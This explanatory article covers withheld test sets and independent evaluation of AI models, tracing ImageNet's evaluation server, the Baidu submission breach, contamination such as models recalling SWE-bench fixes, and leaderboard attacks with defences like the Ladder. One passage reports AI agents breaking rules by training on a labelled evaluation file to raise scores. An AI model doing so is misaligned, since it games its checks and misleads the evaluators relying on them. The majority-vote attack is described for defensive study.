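# Withheld test sets and independent evaluation of AI models: the ImageNet precedent and present practice

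## Why the answers are kept from the people being tested

A withheld test is one whose answers, and sometimes questions, are hidden from the developer, the company or team that built the AI model being tested. The evaluator holds the test and scores the model, and is independent if the developer neither owns nor controls it. The best-known example is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers gave entrants the test photographs but kept the correct answers and did the scoring themselves. The method is still in use. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme to test models that work with both images and text on data that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

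Scoring on unseen data is older than ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. DARPA had funded AI research that promised machine translation or object recognition within months or years and did not deliver, and it needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and their systems were then scored on data that nobody had used to build them.

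### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose a team wants a program that reads handwritten digits. It has 10,000 small images, each with a label giving the correct digit. The team puts 8,000 images into a training set, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. Another 1,000 images form the validation set. The team trains five versions of the model with different settings, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. It then runs that version once on the last 1,000 images, the test set.

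The split guards against two ways a score can make a model look better than it is. A model could memorise all 8,000 training images and still fail on new ones, so its training score means little. The winning version's validation score is also likely to be slightly too high, because the team picked that version partly because it happened to do well on those particular images. The test score avoids both problems as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if a team tries many models on the test set and keeps the one with the smallest error, that error will understate the model's true error, "sometimes substantially".

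"True error" here means the average error the model would make on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, which the error on the test set estimates. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions for a sound estimate. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, they must be drawn independently from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them.

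A benchmark packages this procedure for many teams to use. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset already split for training and evaluation, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by score). Their example is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits much like the one above. The best methods now read about 99.87% of its test images correctly, and researchers regard it as solved. Some evaluators call a single set of questions an "evaluation" and use "benchmark" only for public sets.

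### Sampling error

Even a score that nobody has tampered with is partly luck. A model that gets 80% on one set of 500 questions might get 78% or 82% on another set of the same kind. Sampling error is this chance variation, which comes from testing on a finite number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to calculate it. Imagine that the test's authors drew n questions at random from a very large pool, and that the model answered a share p of them correctly. The standard error of the score is then

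√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it to 0.9 points would take four times as many questions, or 2,000.

Rankings depend on differences between models, which are noisier than the individual scores. If two models each score around 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a gap of less than 5 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them item by item reduces this error, because the models tend to get the same items wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to about 1.8 points. According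 to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. Related questions increase the error. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found it was about three times as large as the simple calculation gives.

This arithmetic cannot detect a leak, because the formula assumes that the questions are a random sample and that the model has no special connection to them. If the developer trained the model on the answers, a larger test would measure the inflated score more precisely but would not correct it.

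### Contamination, adaptive reuse and selective publication

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, and test sets are often on the web. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that statistical theory called for locking test sets in a vault, but researchers posted them online, and that evaluators now neither know nor control what web-trained models were trained on.

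A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. For each problem, a model must fix a fault that human programmers had already fixed, so the solutions were public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details of the task or its solution. For certain problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number. OpenAI compared this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, and stopped reporting scores on the test. The benchmark hid its checking programs from models during the test, but this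 gave limited protection because the problems and fixes were already public.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next submission based on earlier scores on the same test set, and it can happen even if no item leaks. A developer submits a model and gets 80.2%, changes one setting and gets 80.6%, then keeps the change and tries another. Some of these changes make the model better, but others only suit the items in this test, and the developer cannot tell which are which.

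*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how far reusing a test set can, in theory, distort scores. If k models share a test of n items and nobody used earlier scores to design them, every score should lie within about √(log(k)/n) of the model's true accuracy. A simple adaptive strategy, which does use earlier scores, can push the error as high as √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points. The paper also cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks held up far better after years of use than the larger figure would suggest.

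Selective publication means trying many models and publishing only the best result. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, borrows an illustration from the web comic XKCD, in which researchers who test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne eventually find one that passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same thing happens with test scores. If 20 models that would each get 80% in the long run answer 500 questions, and their chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. Readers who see only that score cannot correct for the other 19.

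In practice, these problems make each other worse. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), researchers with full access to a test set presumably publish only the best of the many models they tried, and other researchers then take inspiration from the published designs. Information about the test set therefore gets into models whose builders never looked at it. This is called overfitting to a test set, which means that a model scores better on that test set than on new items of the same kind.

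### What withholding can prevent

When labels are withheld, developers receive the test items but not the answers, so they cannot train on the evaluator's answer key or score themselves against it. The evaluator has to do the scoring, usually with an evaluation server, a computer that compares submitted answers with the withheld labels and returns a score. The evaluator can therefore limit the number of submissions, and this limit restrains adaptive reuse. Developers still learn something about the labels from each score. The evaluator also cannot stop a developer from labelling the items by hand, or remove a copy of the answers that is already on a public web page.

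Protecting against contamination by the test items themselves requires a withheld test set, in which developers receive neither items nor answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce the risk. It was issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Keeping the selection secret is not enough if the items come from public sources, which is one reason OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. A withheld test set does not by itself end adaptive reuse, because a developer who gets a score after every attempt can still tune against questions it has never read.

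A developer that owns a test can run it as often as it likes and publish only the result it prefers, even if the questions are secret. An independent evaluator can record every run and publish the scores without the developer's permission, but its independence helps little if it lets developers choose which of their scores to show.

Evaluators can also overfit, because they often adjust the wording of prompts to get the best performance out of a model. If they do this on the questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends splitting the test into separate parts: two to five items for first experiments, typically 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for a final run. It calls failing to keep these parts separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes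 in this work. Splitting a small test makes the final score considerably less precise. If only 100 of 500 questions remain for the final run, the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.8 points to 4.

### Who holds the test, the answers and the model

ImageNet's organisers based their arrangement on a list of three options from the organisers of Pascal VOC, an earlier and smaller image recognition contest (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The Pascal VOC organisers had tried two of the three (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*).

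The most permissive option is open release, in which the organisers publish both items and answers and participants score themselves, as the Pascal VOC organisers did in 2007. Participants could then use the test data to choose settings and report only the best result, and Everingham and colleagues saw some evidence of this.

In 2008 the organisers began withholding the test labels. Participants had about three months with the unlabelled test images before submitting their results to a server. The organisers accepted one entry per method, and anyone who sent several had to pick one without knowing the test scores. The organisers acknowledged that participants could still judge by eye which settings worked best on the photographs, or even label the test images themselves, and they relied on honesty and a shortage of time to prevent this. They thought the problem might not arise with more abstract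 data, where a person cannot see the answer by looking at an item.

The remaining option is for participants to submit their software, which the organisers run on a test set they keep entirely hidden. Everingham and colleagues considered this the safest option but potentially a hugely expensive one. Entries might mix several programming languages and need graphics processors, and someone had to provide enough machines to run them all in a reasonable time. Russakovsky and colleagues rejected it as infeasible for ImageNet, whose test sets had 40,000 to 100,000 images, and withheld the labels instead.

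A fourth arrangement has since become common. Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving replies. The evaluator keeps the answers, sends the questions through the API and scores the replies. NIST used APIs in a 2026 study to run 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks.

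| Arrangement | Who has the items | Who has the answers | Who runs the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everyone | Everyone | Developer | Developer can tune on the test and report the best score |
| Withheld labels | Developer and evaluator | Evaluator | Developer | Developer can label the items by hand |
| Submitted software | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | High running costs, and the developer must hand over its model |
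| API access | Evaluator, and the developer once testing starts | Evaluator | Developer | Developer can keep the questions |

With API access, the evaluator does not have to install and run someone else's software, but the test becomes less secret. Running the test sends every question through the developer's machines. If the developer stores its traffic, it has the questions but not the answers, which is close to withholding only the labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that data retention varies with the company that serves a model. One alternative is to run the model in a secure enclave, hardware that hides a program's data from the machine's operator and proves which program ran. This would allow double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that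 training produces and that a rival would need to copy the model.

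## How ImageNet's evaluation server worked

ImageNet's organisers took most of their procedure from Pascal VOC, a contest that a small group of computer-vision researchers ran every year from 2005 to 2012 with European Union funding. Entrants wrote programs to decide whether a photograph contained a car, a dog or some other object from a short list. The contest grew from four kinds of object and 1,578 images in its first year to 20 kinds and 9,963 images by 2007.

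At first the PASCAL VOC organisers collected new photographs for each contest. They kept the test labels secret until the contest ended and then published them, according to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues. Publishing them did little harm to the next contest, which used different photographs. New photographs also let the organisers correct mistakes. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, also by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, explains that the 2007 set had too many Christmas trees because the organisers had collected it in January from a website that listed recent photographs first. For 2008 they added random dates to their searches.

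From 2009, Everingham and colleagues kept the old photographs and added new ones each year so that they could compare methods across years. Releasing one year's answers would therefore have revealed part of the next year's. Scores could also give away information about the current test, because a good result on an earlier year's images partly predicted the result on the current ones, so they limited submissions for earlier years too.

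*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage* lists the server's other rules. Participants were to do all their tuning on the training and validation images and run the finished program only once on the test images. To register, they needed an email address from a university or company, which made it harder for one person to open several accounts and get extra submissions.

ImageNet began in 2010 as a contest attached to Pascal VOC, and the two groups of organisers worked together until 2012. It kept Pascal VOC's annual cycle of public training data, withheld test labels, a submission deadline and a workshop. The main change was size, from Pascal VOC's 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010 to ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images.

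### Collecting and labelling the test photographs

ImageNet is also the name of a much larger database, which held 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The organisers took the contest's training images from this database. They could not safely take the test images from it too, because the database and its labels were public. Russakovsky and colleagues describe collecting new photographs for validation and testing instead.

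The ImageNet team searched Flickr and other image search engines for each category's name and its synonyms. To find more pictures, they also searched with a broader term added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw candidate photographs with a definition of the category and marked the ones that contained the object.

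Some categories needed more votes than others, so five people might have to agree that a photograph showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. For each category, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample, and the organisers used those votes to estimate how much agreement made a label reliable. Workers then voted on each remaining photograph until its label reached the required confidence. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found five wrong labels.

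In 2012 this process produced 150,000 photographs. The organisers removed any that duplicated a training image, then chose 50,000 at random as the validation set and released them with their labels. The other 100,000 became the test set. Because the split was random, a team could estimate its test score from its validation score, unless it had tuned its program too closely to the validation images.

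The size of the test set also made it laborious to cheat by labelling the images by hand, which the Pascal VOC organisers had worried about. When Russakovsky and colleagues tested people on the task, their annotators labelled about one image a minute. At that rate, one person would have needed nearly 1,700 hours, or more than 40 weeks of full-time work, to label 100,000 images. Hand labelling could still have improved a cheat's score. The better of the two annotators, who had practised on 500 images, made errors on 5.1% of a sample of 1,500 test images, compared with 6.8% for the winning program of 2014 on the same sample. The other annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, made errors on 12.0% of a smaller sample.

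### From download to result

ImageNet (2012) opened registration for that year's contest on 29 May. On 16 June it released a development kit with the labelled training and validation images, the list of categories and the scoring software. It released the test photographs, without labels, on 10 July. The submission server opened on 11 September and submissions closed on 30 September, so teams had the test photographs for 82 days before the deadline.

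Each team ran its program on its own machines and uploaded a text file of predictions. For the classification task, the file listed up to five categories for each test photograph, with the most confident guess first. The organisers compared the file with the withheld labels. Teams could run the same scoring software on the validation set before uploading.

Text files could still be too large. In the object detection task, which the organisers added in 2013, programs had to draw a box around every object they recognised. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that ten boxes per category per image would produce 80 million boxes and a 2.24-gigabyte file. In practice, entrants could send only the boxes they were most confident about.

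Participants got preliminary results on 8 October 2012, and the full results came out on 13 October, the day after the workshop. No team saw a test score before the deadline, which protected the contest from adaptive reuse of the test set better than a limit on submissions could have.

ImageNet (2014) still allowed each team to enter up to five algorithms. Under a rule taken from Pascal VOC, the same algorithm with different settings did not count as a new one. The organisers would have found this rule hard to enforce, because they saw only the predictions and whatever description the team supplied, and "closed" entries required only an abstract.

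The published tables give each team's best score, which favours teams with several entries, but the effect is tiny on a test of 100,000 images. At an error rate of 16.4%, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points. If a team submitted five equally good programs with independent chance errors, the lowest of the five measured error rates would be, on average, about 0.14 points below the true rate.

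### Top-5 error

The organisers could not afford to label every object in every test photograph, so each photograph had one label. A picture of a strawberry and an apple might have only the label "strawberry", and a program had no way to tell which fruit the organisers had chosen. They therefore allowed five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of test images on which all five guesses are wrong:

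error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the correct label for image i, and cᵢⱼ is the program's jth guess for that image. The function d is 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum of d over the five guesses is 0 if at least one is right.

Suppose the label is "strawberry" and a program outputs Granny Smith, strawberry, fig, pomegranate and banana. The five values of d are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their minimum is 0, so the image counts as correct. If the program had output "pineapple" instead of "strawberry", all five values would be 1 and the image would count as an error, even if the picture did contain a Granny Smith apple.

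Five random guesses among 1,000 categories would give an error of 99.5%, the score of one entry in 2014. The winning program in 2012 had an error of 16.4%, so none of its five guesses matched the label on about 16,400 of the 100,000 photographs.

In the first two years the organisers calculated two other measures. Top-1 error counts only the program's most confident guess, so the answer above would be wrong. Hierarchical error gives a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

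### Hidden labels and the year-round server

The organisers later made the test labels for the 2010 classification task public. Russakovsky and colleagues write that they kept the test labels for all subsequent years hidden "to discourage fine-tuning results on the test data".

Hiding the labels also let the organisers reuse the test. The classification images and labels stayed the same from 2012 to 2017, so six contests used the same test set. This saved the cost of labelling new images and made scores comparable from year to year. The detection task did get some new test images, including 5,500 in 2017.

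After each contest, the organisers opened an automatic server so researchers could keep testing new methods against the hidden labels for the rest of the year. The server for the 2012 test opened in January 2013. In 2014, the server opened on 18 August, the same day the results were announced. For the 2015 contest, the organisers announced the results in December and opened the server in late January (ImageNet, 2015).

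The organisers limited each team to two submissions a week to discourage tuning on the test data. That still allowed 104 submissions a year, so a team could use earlier scores to adapt its models to the test set. Because the classification test set did not change, a team could also use what it had learned from the server in the following year's contest. Withholding scores until the deadline therefore fully protected the test only in 2012, when this test set was new.

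Russakovsky and colleagues reported in 2014 that they had never had a problem with researchers abusing the system. The following year they caught a team from the Chinese company Baidu breaking the server's submission limit.

### The winning scores

Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning entries' error rates for the first five years. The main column of their table covers entries that used only the training data the organisers provided.

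| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Best error with outside training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The figures from 2012 onwards come from the same test set. Comparisons with earlier years are less exact, because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012.

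Outside training data also made the scores harder to interpret. The organisers had removed duplicates between their own training and test images, but that check did not cover images a team gathered elsewhere. Those could have included test images, which came from the public web. From 2014 the organisers ranked entries that used outside data in a separate track.

The winning classification error continued to fall, to about 3.6% in 2015, 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017. Classification was no longer a separate task on this dataset by then, because the rules since 2014 had required teams to submit a box locating the object as well as its category. A team that cared only about categories could submit the whole image as its box.

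### Why the 2012 result was persuasive

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with a deep convolutional neural network, a model with many layers that learns for itself which visual patterns matter. It had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. The leading rival methods converted each image into features that researchers had designed by hand, such as descriptions of local edges, then trained a simpler classifier on those features.

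The network's error was 16.4%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Sampling error could not explain the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test images and recalculated the scores, which gave 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0–16.8% for the winner and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up. The other teams had made little visible progress since 2011, when the winning error was 25.8%, although the additional dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder.

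If the Toronto team had announced the same figure from its own test, other researchers could have asked whether it had picked an easy set of images, tuned its settings on the answers or run the older methods badly. The contest gave much less reason for these doubts. Every team had the same training data and test images. Specialists in the older methods entered their own programs and had every reason to make them work well. The organisers, from Stanford, Stony Brook and MIT, held the answers and calculated all the scores. None of the six competing teams came from those universities.

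Some of the losing entrants had close ties to the contest. Andrew Zisserman, an organiser of Pascal VOC and an adviser to ImageNet's organisers, was on the Oxford team, whose error was 27.0%. Everingham and colleagues, including Zisserman, later wrote that the neural network had "significantly outperformed" methods like those that had dominated Pascal VOC.

It is hard to say how much neutral scoring helped persuade researchers, because other strong evidence soon followed. Most entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams got below 16.4% error on the same test set. Everingham and colleagues also report that other researchers adapted networks trained on ImageNet to the Pascal VOC classification task and made impressive gains, which tuning to ImageNet's test images could not explain. Neutral scoring probably mattered most in the first months, when the main evidence for the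 new method was one team's result and other groups had to decide whether to spend time on it.

### The end of the contest and the move to validation scores

The last annual contest ended in July 2017. ImageNet (2017) announced the results on 17 July and handed its three remaining challenges to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, on 26 July. ImageNet still lists an evaluation server for the 2012–2017 classification test, with the same limit of two submissions a week, and records an update to the test set in October 2019.

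Researchers did not have to use the server, and most later papers on image classification reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead. "ImageNet accuracy" in such papers usually means the validation score. Using the validation set was much more convenient because its labels were public and a team could score a new model as often as it liked without uploading anything.

The validation set had none of the test set's protections, and the contest rules allowed teams to train on it. A team that reported validation accuracy was scoring itself on public answers, as Pascal VOC participants could with the 2007 data. Readers had to trust that the team had not trained on those images or used them to choose its settings. Contest entries and server submissions were still scored on withheld answers, but published research largely stopped using them, in some cases years before the contest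 closed. Researchers later built new ImageNet test sets to find out how much the reuse of public images had inflated the scores.

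## How repeated submissions reveal hidden answers

Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu sent at least 200 sets of predictions to ImageNet's evaluation server. The limit of two submissions a week allowed about 48 in that time. ImageNet (2015) reports that the team used at least 30 accounts and once made more than 40 submissions in five days. The server returned only scores, not the hidden labels, but every score depends on those labels, so a developer who collects enough scores can work out something about them.

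### The Baidu case

On 11 May 2015 Baidu reported a top-5 error of 4.58% on the ImageNet classification test. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) compared this with 4.82% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The organisers noticed the extra submissions on 14 May and contacted the team three days later. In their first notice, on 19 May, they told other researchers about the breach without naming Baidu (ImageNet, 2015).

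The organisers said the extra submissions mattered for two reasons. A team that tests many slightly different programs can pick whichever does best on the test images, which gives it a "small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the test scores to choose which methods to develop further, a choice it should base only on the training and validation images. Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai won the 2013 contest, said this was exactly why the test set sat on a separate server with limited access, according to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015).

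The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams', and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The request covered every task because the tasks shared some data. Press reports described the request as a ban.

Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for exceeding the limit and called it a mistake. Baidu then investigated and found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to submit more than twice a week. It dismissed the team leader, and VentureBeat confirmed that this was Wu. In July the authors withdrew *Deep Image*, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

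Wu denied cheating. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* quotes an email in which he pointed out that the upload page limited "you" to two submissions a week. He took this limit to apply to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten in a week. His reading does not explain the 30 accounts, since five people would have needed only five.

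Machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2015), in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport*, found Wu's explanation plausible. He distinguished between checking scores four times too often to learn more about a model and doing so to game the contest. He suggested that the organisers' submission records might show which had happened. The organisers said they had to stay neutral and could not help any team interpret or review its results.

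### What selection alone could have gained

The advantage from picking the best of many programs is easy to estimate. With 100,000 test images and an error rate of 4.6%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.046 × 0.954/100,000), or about 0.066 percentage points. Suppose Baidu had submitted 200 equally good programs whose scores varied independently by chance. With normally distributed scores, the best of the 200 would on average be about 2.75 standard errors better than the mean, so that program would have looked about 0.18 points better than it really was. Baidu's lead was 0.24 points over Google and 0.36 over Microsoft.

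A team could have gained most of that advantage within the rules. The best of 48 such programs would have looked about 0.15 points better, so going from 48 to 200 adds only about 0.03 points. Google and Microsoft could also have picked the best of several permitted submissions.

Programs from one team share most of their design and training data and tend to get the same images wrong, so they are not independent. Suppose instead that each of the 200 programs is a variant of one starting program and equally good overall, but that on 1% of the images, or 1,000, one of the two is right and the other wrong. Chance would then typically move a variant's score by √1,000, or about 32 images, which is 0.032 points. The best of the 200 variants would look about 0.09 points better than it was.

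Taking 0.09 points off Baidu's lead over Google would leave 0.15 points. The standard error of a difference between two programs on this test is at most about 0.09 points. Baidu may well have had the better program, but after 200 submissions the margin was too small to be sure.

This calculation assumes that the team built all its programs without looking at any scores, so it leaves out the organisers' second concern, that the scores guided the research itself. AIwire gives an earlier Baidu error rate of 5.98%, 1.4 percentage points above the final figure. Picking the luckiest entry explains little of that drop. The rest could have come from real improvements, tuning to the test images, or both.

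### Why the usual error bound fails

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how far scores can drift from the truth when developers learn from them. Write R_S(f) for the error of a classifier f on a test set S of n items, and R_D(f) for its true error. If a developer fixes k classifiers before seeing any score, then

Pr{|R_S(f) − R_D(f)| > ε for at least one of them} ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The chance that a single classifier's score on n test items is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that at least one of k classifiers is off by that much is at most k times that bound. With 4,000 items and 1,000 classifiers, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the truth. For a million classifiers, the margin grows only to 4.7 points.

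The bound requires every classifier to be independent of the test items. In adaptive reuse, the developer chooses classifier number t by some procedure A that takes account of the earlier classifiers and their scores:

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

The scores depend on the test set, so f_t does too. A different sample of test items would have produced different scores and might have led the developer to build a different classifier.

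A valid bound has to cover every classifier the developer might have submitted after any possible sequence of scores. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so k submissions can produce up to (n + 1)^k sequences. For classifiers fixed in advance, the possible error is of order √(log(k)/n). Replacing k with (n + 1)^k raises it to order √(k log(n)/n). With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, the new margin is more than 100 percentage points, so the bound is useless.

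### The majority-vote attack

Large errors of this kind can really happen. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test with two possible labels, 0 and 1, that works without looking at the test items:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Record the error of each list.
3. Keep the lists with an error of 50% or less.
4. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists gave.

For example, on a five-item test, three lists of labels can each get three right, while their majority vote gets four right.

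| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| List A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| List B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| List C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

On a larger test, each kept list is barely better than chance. Its average advantage on a test of n items is about 0.4/√n, or 0.63 percentage points for 4,000 items, so it labels any one item correctly with a probability of about 50.6%. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps about 500, the majority vote of the kept lists will be right on about 61% of the items, while the best single list out of 1,000 would typically be right on only 52.6%. On new items, the majority vote would be right only half the time.

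Blum and Hardt prove that the attack can create a bias of order √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. The bias doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many test items. They also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. Over five repetitions, the reported error became more misleading as the number of submissions grew, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. The attacker did not need to know which labels counted, and only needed one adaptive step, the final submission, which used the earlier scores.

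Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing every label in the worse lists instead of discarding those lists. On a test of 1,000 items, the reported accuracy rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

Random guessing would work much less well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examined how extra classes limit the possible bias for an attacker who initially knows none of the labels. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how the largest possible bias depends on the numbers of classes, submissions and items.

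A competent developer, however, knows something about the labels. It could take two good programs and, for each image, randomly choose which program's answer to submit. Each image then has at most two possible answers, however many categories there are. Suppose the two programs are equally accurate, and on 2% of ImageNet's test images exactly one of them is right. Submitting 200 random mixtures and taking a majority vote of the higher-scoring half would make the final entry look about 0.14 percentage points better than it was. With 48 mixtures, the gain would be about 0.07 points.

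There is no evidence that Baidu did this. But ordinary tuning can have a similar effect, because a developer keeps the changes that improved the score and combines them. Baidu got its 4.58% result by averaging the predictions of six models. If it chose those models using test scores, information about the labels could have entered the final entry that way.

### Submission limits and rounded scores

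Limiting submissions reduces k, and with it the largest possible bias. The limit also slows honest developers, who have to rely more on their own validation data.

Rounding the scores interferes with the majority-vote attack only if the rounding is coarse. The attack still works if scores are accurate to about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 4,000 items, that is 1.6 percentage points. At the time of Blum and Hardt's paper, the competition website Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places, which would have interfered with the attack only on tests of more than 10 billion items. To interfere with it on ImageNet, the organisers would have had to round scores to steps of more than about 0.3 points, which could have hidden the difference between Baidu and Google.

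### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle also splits the hidden labels into two parts. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard throughout the competition. After it closes, Kaggle scores the entries on the other part to produce a private leaderboard, which determines the winners. In its Photo Quality Prediction competition, which had 200 teams, 3,600 of the 12,000 test items counted towards the public leaderboard and 8,400 towards the private one.

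Entrants see no private scores until it is too late to use them, as in ImageNet's 2012 contest. The majority-vote attack would have gained nothing on a private leaderboard, because its final entry did no better than chance on the 8,000 labels outside the public score. Most entrants do not seem to overfit badly even to the public items. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of such overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle competitions.

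The public leaderboard remains easy to manipulate. Zheng argues that this matters even though it does not affect the prizes, because a misleading leaderboard encourages inexperienced entrants to overfit and ranks honest ones below attackers. The private part of the test set gives full protection for only one competition, so the next one needs new items.

A private test set does not reveal every broken rule either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares AI agents that build machine-learning models. Runs that broke the rules by training on a labelled evaluation file scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on a hidden test set, while the best run that obeyed the rules scored 0.7695. The file contained extra labelled data from the same year as the hidden set, so training on it improved the models' performance on data they had never seen. The hidden scores were therefore valid for the models,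 but they did not compare the agents fairly.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that gives developers less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, updates a developer's displayed error only when a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, η. If R_{t−1} is the displayed error before submission t, the rule is:

- If R_S(f_t) < R_{t−1} − η, display R_S(f_t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
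- Otherwise, display R_{t−1} again.

The first submission always receives a score. With a step of one percentage point, three submissions might go as follows.

| Submission | Error on the test set | Error needed for an update | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.4% | Below 29% | 28% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the second submission's 0.6-point gain, which might be due to chance. The developer learns from the Ladder only that the second submission's error was at least 29%.

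The proof that this works again relies on counting the possible sequences of scores. With one-point steps, the displayed error can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions the developer makes. The whole sequence can therefore be recorded by listing each new displayed error and when it appeared. For 1,000 submissions, this takes at most about 1,900 bits, compared with about 12,000 bits for 1,000 exact scores on a 4,000-item test. Fewer sequences are therefore possible, so a developer who responds to the scores can arrive at fewer different classifiers.

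With a suitable step size, the displayed error will, with high probability, stay within an amount of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

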